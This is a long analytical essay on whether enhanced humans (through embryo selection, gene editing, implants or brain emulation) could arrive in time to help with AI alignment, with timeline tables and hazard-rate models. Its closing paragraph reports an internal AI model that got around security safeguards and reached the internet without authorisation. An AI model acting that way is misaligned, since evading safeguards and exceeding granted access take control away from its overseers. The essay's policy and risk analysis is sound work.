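No one knows when strong methods will work, so the table below uses 2035 and 2045 as examples, not forecasts. A method "works" when a clinic can use it to start a healthy pregnancy.

| Method | Year it works | First children born | Aged 20 | Aged 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Available now | 2027 | 2047 | 2052 |
| Strong method, earlier example | 2035 | 2036 | 2056 | 2061 |
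| Strong method, later example | 2045 | 2046 | 2066 | 2071 |

A child selected today would turn 20 in 2047, three years before the late date for expert-level automation (2050) but long after the early and middle dates (2027 and 2031). That child would probably be only a few points more intelligent than an unselected sibling. For strongly enhanced people to turn 20 by 2050, a strong enhancement method would have to work by 2029. That is very unlikely, because the most advanced published experiment on human embryos has edited two sites.

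These dates are for the first children, and there may not be many of them. Doctors would have good reason to check that those children were healthy before helping to produce many more. If strong methods worked in 2035 and clinics waited until the first children were five, the next group would be born in about 2042 and turn 20 in about 2062.

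## How long adult brain interventions and brain emulation would take

An adult who received an effective brain treatment could be doing research within a few years, without the 20-year wait for a child to grow up. Researchers could also choose who received it, starting with people who already work on alignment and have shown good judgement. Brain emulation could start from an adult brain too. Of the enhancement routes, these seem the most likely to produce strong enhancement before developers hand alignment research over to AI.

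But none of them works yet, so date H depends mostly on how long it takes to invent one. Benson-Tilsen thinks a treated adult might then need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking that the treatment made possible.

### Editing genes in adult brains

In adult gene editing, doctors would write the variants that polygenic scores link to higher IQ into an adult's brain cells. The editing molecules would have to reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons. That is difficult because the lining of the brain's blood vessels keeps most large molecules out, and the immune system may attack whatever gets through.

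The editors can also damage DNA, and doctors can't discard damaged cells from a living brain as a laboratory can from a dish. If each edit harmed one cell in a thousand (an invented rate), 200 edits would harm about 18% of the cells.

Even perfect edits would do less in an adult than in an embryo. Many of the relevant genes are no longer active, childhood learning periods are over, and some cells would never receive the edits. These losses multiply. To use invented numbers again, if edits that would add 60 IQ points in an embryo could have only half that effect in an adult and reached only half the cells, the gain might be about 15 points. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen puts the "optimistic ceiling" at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points.

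A gain of that size would still be extremely valuable if doctors could choose who received it. About 250,000 people alive today should have an IQ above 160. Three more standard deviations would bring any of them to Benson-Tilsen's target, and two would bring them to at least 190. So the ceiling alone is not a reason to dismiss adult editing. The larger problem is that it would require hundreds of edits in billions of cells, while the Columbia team that edited human embryos changed two sites in single cells.

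Benson-Tilsen also suggests treating adults with signalling molecules that control brain development, perhaps to restore a child's ability to learn. A few molecules might switch on whole networks of genes, as hormones do, without the need to edit hundreds of genetic variants. He says he hasn't looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. It may fail if the adult brain has permanently lost the long-range connections that childhood learning depends on.

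### Brain implants

Neuralink and its competitors are developing implants mainly to restore lost abilities. People with paralysis have used such implants to control a computer by thinking about moving. This doesn't show that an implant could make a healthy person better at reasoning.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would do much for creative or philosophical thinking, because nobody knows how to write a program that would transform brain signals in a way the brain could use. A commenter on his overview says implants could most easily improve working memory, access to information and calculation, while improving critical thinking or comprehension would be much harder. People already get much of the easier kind of help from a laptop.

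Benson-Tilsen is more interested in using electrodes to connect parts of the brain to one another. White matter, the long-distance wiring between brain areas, makes up about half the volume of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's. This suggests to him that long-range communication is important for intelligence. Metal wires or optical fibres could carry signals faster than nerve fibres, and neurons might learn to use the new connections as they do natural ones.

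He guesses that a major improvement would require more than a million connections. The implants available when he wrote in 2024 had fewer than 10,000. Later sources do not suggest that this gap has closed. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) says that implanted electrode arrays like Neuralink's usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that high-density research probes can record several thousand.

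Past progress gives a rough idea of how long it could take to record a million neurons. Schons says electrodes could record about five cells in the 1980s. Growth from five to 1,000 in 40 years means a doubling about every five years, and at that rate electrodes would reach a million neurons in about 2078. If they can already record 5,000, which is one reading of "several thousand", the number has doubled every four years and would reach a million in about 2057. More investment could speed this up. But these figures cover only recording, and Benson-Tilsen's proposal also requires sending signals into a million places.

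Optical methods have already recorded the activity of a million neurons in mice. Researchers genetically alter the neurons so that they glow when active, then watch them through a microscope. This requires opening the skull and covers an area only a few millimetres wide. Electrodes may therefore not be the fastest way to a million connections, but researchers would have to turn this laboratory technique into an implant that is safe for healthy people.

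Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which Benson-Tilsen considers unsafe at the scale of millions of connections. Losing a million neurons, about 0.001% of the brain's total, might be tolerable if the loss were spread evenly, but the dead neurons would be next to the electrodes, in the areas the implant was supposed to improve.

Linking two people's brains might require about a hundredth as many connections as rewiring one brain, so Benson-Tilsen expects it to be feasible sooner. He doesn't know whether linking would make the pair much better at philosophical problems than talking would.

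### Transplanted neurons

Another approach is to grow more than 100 million neurons in the laboratory and put them into an adult's brain. That would increase the number of neurons by only about 0.1%, but surgeons could concentrate them in areas used for reasoning. The neurons would have to survive, connect to the right cells and do something useful.

An experiment published in *Nature* in September 2026 showed that human neurons can do the first two surprisingly well in mice. In *Scientists Unleash Franken-Mice With Brains That Are Nearly Half Human*, Landymore (2026) reports that Stanford researchers engineered mice to lack a cortex, the outer part of the brain, and implanted human neurons made from skin cells. A few hundred neurons grew into several million, connected with the rest of the brain, and came to fill nearly half of its volume. The mice behaved mostly normally.

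This answers some of the doubt about whether transplanted tissue can integrate, but it is far from enhancement. The researchers had removed the competing tissue in advance, whereas a healthy adult has no empty space for new cortex. The mice would otherwise have lacked a cortex, so their normal behaviour is a sign of restored function rather than greater intelligence.

One reader of the overview, who says he spent years researching enhancement before moving to AI alignment, thinks transplants are even harder than Benson-Tilsen suggests. The new connections people grow after a brain injury sometimes make them worse off, and he thinks badly connected neurons are a bigger problem than too few neurons. Adding neurons also may not help if the limit on problem-solving is communication between distant brain areas.

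### Whether adult methods would really be faster

Benson-Tilsen agrees that a strong method for enhancing adults, if available within a couple of decades, would be better than waiting for children to grow up. But he expects developing one to take decades without an enormous research programme.

His main reason is the lack of data. Polygenic scores draw on data from huge numbers of people, but nobody has comparable data on electrodes or transplants. A researcher might treat one volunteer, wait a year and have a single data point. Even that would be hard to interpret, because people do better on intelligence tests with practice.

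Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would help a person do philosophy. Human trials would therefore have to run one after another, with each result guiding the next design. To use invented numbers, if each round took three years and a good method took seven rounds, the work would take 21 years, about as long as pregnancy, childhood and training. An adult method could therefore lose its whole speed advantage before anyone benefited.

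Medical researchers also have little reason to try enhancing adult brains. One commenter described an interview in which the neuroscientist Rajesh Rao, who has connected two people's brains using devices outside the skull, said his colleagues avoid anything that looks like enhancement and keep to treating illness. Benson-Tilsen knows of no method for adults that is both feasible soon and backed by strong reasons to expect it to work.

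People more hopeful about adult enhancement make some good points. The reader who doubts transplants sees much more potential in brain implants than Benson-Tilsen does. Another argues that no single method has to add seven standard deviations of intelligence, because people made two standard deviations smarter could develop the next improvement. Someone replied that such people might still need about ten years to master a new field. That objection is weaker if the first volunteers are already experts in neuroscience or alignment, since they would need much less retraining.

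Large-scale funding could also let teams run many experiments in parallel. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and would have some hope that it would succeed. His estimate of decades reflects the present level of effort, not a biological limit. But even with parallel experiments, it would still take months or years to see whether each treatment worked.

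### What a brain emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues define a brain emulation as a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

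To build a brain emulation, researchers record neurons firing in living brains, then slice and image a dead brain to trace how its neurons connect. They use both kinds of data to build a computer model, then test whether it responds as the real brain would.

Tracing connections has advanced fastest. In 2024 the FlyWire project finished mapping an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a map released in September 2026 covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. Researchers have also imaged about a cubic millimetre each of mouse brain and human cortex, but a whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres and a whole human brain about 1.2 million.

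Recording neural activity is much further behind. Schons writes that nobody has recorded the firing of every neuron in any adult animal's brain. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, researchers have recorded at most about half of them, for a few minutes, while holding the worm still. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of larger brains to remain very incomplete for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to learn to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

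Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real speed. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan that was about a million times too coarse to show individual connections, so the model was not an emulation of a human brain, though it was as large as one.

### The "uploaded" fly

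In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, shown beside its simulated brain activity. Its chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", but the company claims much less in its technical account.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team connected an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing virtual body. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the virtual fly touches sugar, for example, the program activates the matching taste neurons and calculates how activity spreads through the brain over 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, moves the body and repeats the cycle.

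The brain model sends commands such as "turn" or "go forward", and controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies work out how to move the legs. Eon's team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the company concedes that the visual activity in the video is somewhat "decorative". The model also leaves out learning and hunger.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short program could produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The brain model may be doing something realistic, but the fly's behaviour can't show whether it is.

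Neuroscientists at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly's body and trained the network between them until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the realistic walking was no evidence that the brain model was right. The paper's reviewers wanted a further test with the worm's wiring scrambled, because the worm's brain also produces rhythms that might have helped the fly walk. Eon built its system differently, so the experiment isn't a direct test of Eon's fly, but it shows that lifelike behaviour is not enough to validate an emulation.

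A better test would compare activity inside the model with activity in a real brain, including after researchers switch particular neurons on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no agreed standard for this, and Carboncopies, a brain-emulation foundation, called for one after Eon's announcement. The virtual fly is a useful combination of models, but it falls well short of a faithful emulation as defined in the 2025 report, which Philip Shiu of Eon's team co-wrote.

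Eon's next target is even harder to reconcile with the report. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* says the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, by about March 2028. A mouse has 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a fly. A US National Institutes of Health programme hopes to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and, by 2033, to have built what a complete wiring map requires. Eon would need a complete map five years before that, along with far more recordings than anyone has.

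### Neurons that learn

An emulation that could do alignment research would have to remember what it read yesterday. Most existing brain models can't do this because they include only the fast signaling between neurons. In a living brain, connections between neurons also strengthen or weaken over minutes or hours, and form or disappear over days or weeks.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo written with help from Claude, compares current brain models to an AI system with frozen weights. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn or form new memories. Benson-Tilsen raises the same problem, saying that researchers understand little about processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and that most people working on emulation focus on other problems.

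These slow processes are hard to study because imaging a connection in enough detail destroys the tissue, so researchers can't observe the same connection before and after it changes. They can grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them and image them at different times, but neurons in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain. Nobody knows how many of these measurements are necessary, but the memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and that 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

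Small mistakes in the learning rules could have large effects. Patients can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that the fast processes can tolerate considerable damage. But small chemical changes can alter learning and emotion. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, make it harder to form memories, and some antidepressants change how people process emotions. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first, then gradually develop a different personality or worse judgement.

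Some readers of the critique of Eon's fly think emulations could tolerate more errors than this suggests. One notes that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers remove connections or add noise, and that individual neurons may matter less in larger brains. A different reader replies that random errors tend to cancel out but the same error in every neuron does not, and gives the effect of a tiny dose of LSD as an example. A wrong learning rule would also repeat the same error in every neuron.

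### Costs and dates for emulation

Estimates of the cost of mapping a mouse brain have fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the project would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and human correction of the tracing another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. Laboratories can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size so that ordinary microscopes can see the connections, and they can label each neuron with a unique combination of coloured proteins. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces the human correction work by a factor of about 80.

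Cost estimates for a human brain vary much more. Mapping costs about $100 per neuron for small animals, which would come to $8.6 trillion for a person. Schons extrapolates from the expected cost for a mouse and gets about $100 billion for the first human map. According to the memo, a scan using faster microscopes might cost only about $4 billion. But finishing it in a year would take about 16,000 of them, and no one has built one with both the necessary speed and resolution.

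Schons thinks someone could build an accurate emulation of a fly or young zebrafish within three to eight years. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, costing about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, costing tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. AI would help with tracing and modelling, but he doubts it would shorten the whole timetable much, because many steps involve handling biological tissue.

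Other forecasts are mostly similar. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers reported that traders on the prediction market Manifold were more optimistic, giving it a 48% chance by 2039. Another reader objected that such markets are weak evidence about distant events because traders prefer bets that pay out soon.

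Even the late 2040s could be too early for an emulation that does research. According to the memo, forecasts usually concern a model that runs for a few seconds, not one that learns for months. Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not be a copy of any particular researcher. The emulation might need an education, and it would be no more intelligent than an ordinary person until somebody worked out how to improve it.

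AI could bring the date forward, but probably not to before A. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a superintelligent AI would need at least six months to produce a human emulation, and more realistically over a year. Neurons would still take months to mature, and the AI would have to test its methods on mice before it scanned a person. Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run.

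### The danger of partial success

Researchers working on emulation might learn enough about the brain to build a powerful AI before they could reproduce a human mind faithfully, a risk that other kinds of enhancement mostly avoid. The rules by which neurons learn are a major gap in today's brain models, and knowing them would be extremely useful to AI developers, whose systems need far more examples than people do. Benson-Tilsen warns that a system built this way, unlike the brain of a person with edited genes, could grow well beyond the size of a skull.

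An emulation might also lack human values. He says that the deeper parts of the brain, which he considers especially important for values, vary more in structure than the cortex and would be harder to model. A team in a hurry might copy the cortex well and fill in the rest by trial and error until the system performed well. The result could solve problems very well but have motives nobody understood, which is the problem emulation was supposed to avoid.

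The memo gives some reason to think the effect on AI progress would be small for now. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress. That estimate is an average, so it allows for a small chance of a major discovery. The risk would matter more if governments had halted ordinary AI development, because brain research could then become a way around the ban.

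None of these routes is likely to produce strongly enhanced researchers by 2027 or 2031, the early and middle dates for expert-level AI. Emulation might just arrive before 2050, the late date, if everything went as well as Schons hopes. The implant dates below only extend the past growth in electrode recordings, and there is no specific forecast for gene editing or transplants.

| Route | Stage reached | Main obstacle | When it might work |
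|---|---|---|---|
| Adult gene editing | A proposal, with an optimistic ceiling of 30 to 45 IQ points | Making hundreds of safe edits across billions of brain cells | Decades away at present funding (Benson-Tilsen) |
| Brain implants | Electrodes record up to several thousand neurons | Reaching a million connections without killing too many neurons | About 2057 to 2078, from figures in Schons and Zanichelli and colleagues |
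| Neural transplants | Several million human neurons working in mice that lacked a cortex | Connecting new neurons usefully in a healthy adult brain | Decades away at present funding (Benson-Tilsen) |
| Brain emulation | Complete fly wiring maps and simplified models that cannot learn | Recording neurons and finding the rules by which they learn | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later (Schons) |

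## Calculating the value of enhancement that arrives late

Strongly enhanced researchers will probably arrive after AI can do alignment research, but Benson-Tilsen has a simple way to calculate the value of the chance that they arrive sooner. He uses a hazard rate, h, which is the chance that an AI that destroys humanity arrives in a given year if none has arrived before. The chance that no such AI has arrived after n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ.

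Suppose enhanced people would solve alignment in year 50, and extra work on enhancement today would let them solve it in year 40. The extra work makes a difference only if the AI would have arrived between those two years, so it reduces the chance of catastrophe by:

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

If a strong genetic method worked in 2035, the first people born through it would have done ten years of research by year 40, counting from 2026. If it worked in 2045, they would have done so by year 50.

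| Hazard rate per year | Chance of no catastrophe by year 40 | Chance of no catastrophe by year 50 | Value of finishing ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 61% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 45% | 36% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

The value peaks at a hazard rate of about 2%, because at lower rates the AI is less likely to arrive during the ten years that matter, and at higher rates it has probably arrived before then. Thorstad (2022) similarly found in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that, under a range of assumptions, pessimism about the level of existential risk in general tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

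Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) has a more detailed model, in which enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for 20 years after someone invents a strong method. They then work through ten stages of research in sequence, averaging two years each. Inventing the method in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the chance of catastrophe by 3.1 percentage points at a hazard rate of 3%, 1.8 points at 5%, and about 0.26 points at 10%.

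### Uncertainty about the hazard rate

These results depend so heavily on the hazard rate that the way people handle their uncertainty about it matters. Suppose someone thinks 5% and 20% are equally likely. The correct method is to calculate the value at each rate and average the two, which gives 2.6 points. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the true rate is 5%. Putting the average rate of 12.5% into the formula instead gives 0.35 points, about a seventh as much.

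*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 mistakes, including this kind, where someone uses a single estimate and discards the error bars. This mistake also explains why Benson-Tilsen puts so much effort into arguing against confidence in short timelines. Someone deciding between a 5% rate and a 20% rate would have to be about 98% sure of the higher one before the value fell to 0.1 points.

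The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. It could be very high while AI companies rapidly scale up today's methods, then fall if those methods prove insufficient. With a rate of 20% for five years and 3% afterwards, finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 is still worth about 3 percentage points. So extreme danger over the next few years would make late enhancement worthless only if the danger also stayed high after those years passed without a catastrophe.

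### Making the model less favourable

Benson-Tilsen's calculation assumes that catastrophe is certain unless the enhanced people finish first, and that they always succeed if they have enough time. He acknowledges both simplifications and says the results should come down to allow for them. If a is the chance that automated alignment works and s is the chance that enhanced people succeed, the value becomes:

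(1 − a) × s × [(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰]

With both chances at 50%, finishing ten years sooner is worth about 1.3 points at a hazard rate of 5%, 0.24 points at 10% and 0.003 points at 20%.

Even these figures may be too high, because a and s are related. Enhanced people are needed only if automated alignment has failed, which is most likely if alignment is extremely hard. In the worst case, half of the possible situations are so easy that both AI and enhanced people succeed, and the other half are so hard that both fail. Each would then succeed 50% of the time, but enhancement would add nothing.

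The value of s should therefore be the chance that enhanced people succeed where AI has failed, excluding cases in which ordinary researchers would have succeeded with the same extra decades. In the comments on *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), Benson-Tilsen says more brainpower would give people a relatively better chance at alignment, "though maybe not a high chance". If s is 20%, the value of enhancement falls to about 0.5 points at a hazard rate of 5% and 0.1 points at 10%.

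The formula treats the arrival of AGI and the catastrophe as one event, but years could pass between them, which would make enhancement more valuable. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics expects AI systems to start building their own successors within a few years, but expects each round of learning to be slow because it requires training a new model. He thinks the process could take many years to speed up dramatically. If catastrophe came ten years after AGI, enhanced people would effectively have ten more years. With AGI arriving at 10% a year, finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 would then be worth 2.8 points before the adjustments for a and s, instead of 1.0. Benson-Tilsen finds such a slow process odd and expects a fully artificial intelligence to improve much faster.

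### If AI fails where people can see it

From here on, h is the yearly chance that AI capable of taking over alignment research arrives, whether or not it causes a catastrophe. At 10% a year, the chance that such AI arrives within 40 years is 98.5%. The formula gives enhancement no value in any of those cases. But if AI-run alignment research failed visibly before the damage was irreversible, governments or companies might halt AI development. Alignment would still be unsolved, and enhanced people could grow up during the halt.

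Let v be the chance, once AI arrives, that automated alignment fails, people notice in time, this leads to a halt, and the halt lasts until the enhanced people have finished. Suppose, using invented numbers, that automated alignment fails 50% of the time, people notice 40% of those failures in time, half of the failures they notice lead to a halt, and half of those halts last long enough. Then v is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

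The total value of having enhanced people finish in year 40, compared with never having them, has two parts:

- if AI has not arrived by year 40: (1 − h)⁴⁰ × (1 − a) × s
- if AI arrived earlier and development stopped: [1 − (1 − h)⁴⁰] × v × s

The table uses 50% for a and s, and 5% for v.

| Chance per year that AI arrives | Value if AI has not arrived by year 40 | Value from a halt after visible failure | Total |
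|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 points | 2.2 points | 5.4 points |
| 10% | 0.4 points | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 0.003 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

These totals are larger than the earlier figures partly because they measure the value of having enhancement at all, rather than of getting it ten years sooner. The split between the two parts matters more here than the size of the total. For someone who expects AI soon, almost all the value of enhancement comes from the possibility of a halt. At 10% a year, the halt contributes more than the chance of late AI when v is above about 0.75%. That threshold doesn't depend on s, the chance that enhanced people succeed, because s affects both parts equally.

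However, v could easily be below 5%. At 10% a year, there is a 65% chance that AI arrives within the first ten years, and a halt that began then would have to last at least 30 years. Most proposed pauses are much shorter. Nick Bostrom (2026), for example, argues that from the point of view of people alive now, it would often be best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A brief pause might give researchers time to run more tests, but it would end before a child could grow up.

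If nobody detects a failure, developers would have no reason to stop, so enhancement has no such role. Enhanced people could help only if the mistake happened to stay harmless until they grew up. In the example above, people miss 60% of the failures, so 30% of all cases in which AI arrives first end in an undetected failure.

Better error detection would therefore make enhancement more valuable. If people noticed 80% of the failures in time instead of 40%, v would double to 10%, and the value from a halt would double too. Someone who wants enhanced researchers to matter has a strong reason to support work on evaluating AI-produced research now, even though that work is usually seen as part of the competing plan.

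### Whether to spend money and talent on it

A small reduction in risk can still be worthwhile if it takes few resources to achieve. Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement takes few resources to accelerate because so few people work on it. He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation, or the third working to speed up enhancement.

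Diminishing returns are a reasonable argument for working on enhancement, the smaller field. If every doubling of a field's workforce produced the same improvement, the third person in one field would add roughly a thousand times as much as the 3,000th person in another. Enhancement could then be the better choice for one more person even if it were far less promising overall. But the assumption is doubtful for a field that needs laboratories and years of cell biology, because three people may be too few to make any progress.

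Benson-Tilsen's own cost estimate shows how far the field is from the necessary scale. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop a strong genetic method within five or ten years, not counting the time for children to grow up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, planned to give $2 million to $4 million to human self-enhancement in 2026, out of $20 million to $40 million in total. That is a substantial share of one donor's budget but at most 2% of what Benson-Tilsen thinks the work needs. (He is one of the people advising the fund on these grants.)

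If the full amount brought a strong method forward by ten years, and a and s were both 50%, each percentage point of reduced risk would cost about $150 million to $800 million at a hazard rate of 5%, and about $800 million to $4 billion at a hazard rate of 10%. These figures leave out any benefit from a halt, and they rely on a cost estimate that Benson-Tilsen offers only as a rough guess.

The case against spending this money is that other work could help sooner. Riccardo Zucco, commenting on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), calls enhancement a highly indirect way to reduce AI risk and thinks work on alignment itself is more tractable. He adds that an aligned superintelligence could help people develop enhancement faster and more safely. He would fund enhancement only as a hedge.

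In the model, with a and s at 50% and a hazard rate of 10%, finishing enhancement ten years sooner reduces risk by about as much as raising the chance that automated alignment works from 50% to 50.24%. With a hazard rate of 5%, it is equivalent to raising that chance to about 51.3%. Anyone who thinks a few hundred million dollars could raise the chance by more than that should spend the money on automated alignment.

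Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on alignment research, concluded that more resources "basically" don't help it at the moment. If he is right, enhancement is easily the better use of those resources, since spending them on alignment research would achieve almost nothing. But his experience was mostly with people working on conceptual problems, and Anthropic's agents have since shown that money can buy rapid progress on at least some well-defined ones. Zucco suggests that AI could develop enhancement later, but this requires an aligned AI first, so it doesn't help if alignment fails.

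Some people prefer to prepare for AI arriving soon, because that scenario is more neglected and more likely to end in a takeover. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that longer timelines have advantages too, including more time to gather resources and improve strategic understanding. Much safety research can expand later if AI development turns out to be slow. Genetic enhancement can't make up for a late start in the same way, because no amount of money spent in 2045 will produce an enhanced 20-year-old by 2050. That makes a modest early investment more reasonable as a hedge than its small average benefit suggests, but it is a weaker argument for moving most safety researchers into biology.

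### Abler people could speed up dangerous AI

In the model so far, enhancement can only help. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects reasons why it might increase the risk from AI. He doesn't believe all of them, but some give him "real pause". He assumes that enhancement will be widely available, since restricting it to people with good intentions would be ethically fraught and probably impossible. Some enhanced people would then work on making AI more capable.

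Enhanced people might speed up AI capabilities research more than they speed up alignment. Benson-Tilsen separates research that scales up proven ideas in large datacentres from research that looks for fundamentally new ideas. The search for new ideas is limited mainly by brainpower, so enhanced people would probably accelerate it most. It is also harder to regulate, because people can do it with ordinary computers. Large-scale research would benefit less directly, but its companies offer money and status and are good at recruiting talented people.

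Alignment research is less able to use extra intelligence than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can try an idea, see whether the system improves, and combine the idea with others. In alignment, a new idea often just rules out some possible solutions, and people have to understand many of these constraints before they know where to look, so the work is harder to divide among many researchers. Benson-Tilsen also thinks alignment depends more on patience, wisdom and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, which may not increase much with IQ. Many moderately enhanced people could therefore help capabilities considerably while doing little for alignment.

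One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay offers a rough test of whether intelligence makes people more concerned about AI risk. If the usual bell curve applied worldwide, about 11 million people would have an IQ above 145 (other readers think the true number is lower), yet almost none of them work on the problem. This is weak evidence about people with an IQ of 205, but it suggests that high intelligence alone doesn't lead people to work on AI safety.

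In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen gives several arguments on the other side, including the reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a coincidence if the current level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. In part 2, he replies that this might not be a coincidence, because laws and institutions have adapted to the people who exist now, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them. The reversal test is therefore more convincing for a gradual increase than for a new group of people far outside the present range.

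He also argues that people might feel less need for AGI if millions of very capable humans were already curing diseases and inventing new technologies. More capable AI researchers might also recognise the danger of what they were building, although he admits that very intelligent people can deceive themselves. Many capable researchers work at AI companies today, which suggests that recognising the danger often isn't enough to make researchers stop.

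If enhanced people arrive late, they also have less opportunity to do harm. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, there is only about a 4% chance that it won't have arrived by year 30, when the first enhanced people turn 20. Without a halt to AI development, they could do little good or harm. But if AI is likely to arrive soon, most of the value of enhancement depends on a halt, and enhanced people could also do the most damage during one, because a government can shut down a large datacentre much more easily than it can stop a brilliant researcher from finding a way to build AGI without one.

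Some harm could come before the enhanced people grow up. Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI developers might hurry because they expected enhanced people to replace or stop them, and that governments might race to build AGI if a rival country had an enhancement programme. In his basic model, a small rise in the hazard rate would cancel the benefit of accelerating enhancement. If bringing enhancement forward from year 50 to year 40 raised the hazard rate from 5% to 6.2%, the chance of reaching a solution safely would be the same as without the acceleration.

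## What a halt to AI development or faster biology would change

On most forecasts, enhanced researchers will arrive before expert-level AI only if something delays AI or speeds up enhancement by decades. Governments could delay AI by halting its development. AI might speed up enhancement by doing some of the biological research, although an AI good enough to help much might already be able to do alignment research.

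### Using a halt to make people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down frontier AI development first, then use the time to enhance people. They consider enhancement the most promising of several non-AI options and recommend investing in others too. They hope for researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, so good at catching their own biases that they would no longer expect an idea to work when it wouldn't.

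They accept that such a group might try to seize power. To reduce that risk, they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in an institution with well-designed incentives. These conditions suit adult treatments better than genetic methods, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people can support a shutdown without supporting enhancement, and can debate afterwards whether to ban or subsidise it. This makes sense as a way to build a coalition, but if the debate delayed research on genetic enhancement by five years, the first enhanced people would grow up five years later, and the halt would have to last five years longer.

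In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) describes a treaty that could impose a halt, drawing on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. An international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. Scher cites arms control agreements as precedents, but accepts that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

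Supporters of a halt also have to explain what they would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that proposals to slow down in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He thinks a slowdown is worthwhile now because current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of such lessons. Amodei wants today's researchers to spend the extra time studying AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that those researchers would succeed and want to use the time to produce better ones.

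A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* who works on gene editing says it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no "game plan" for it. The commenter still thinks alignment will most likely be solved by smart people working on it now.

### The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies slowed down in 2026, but only briefly. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

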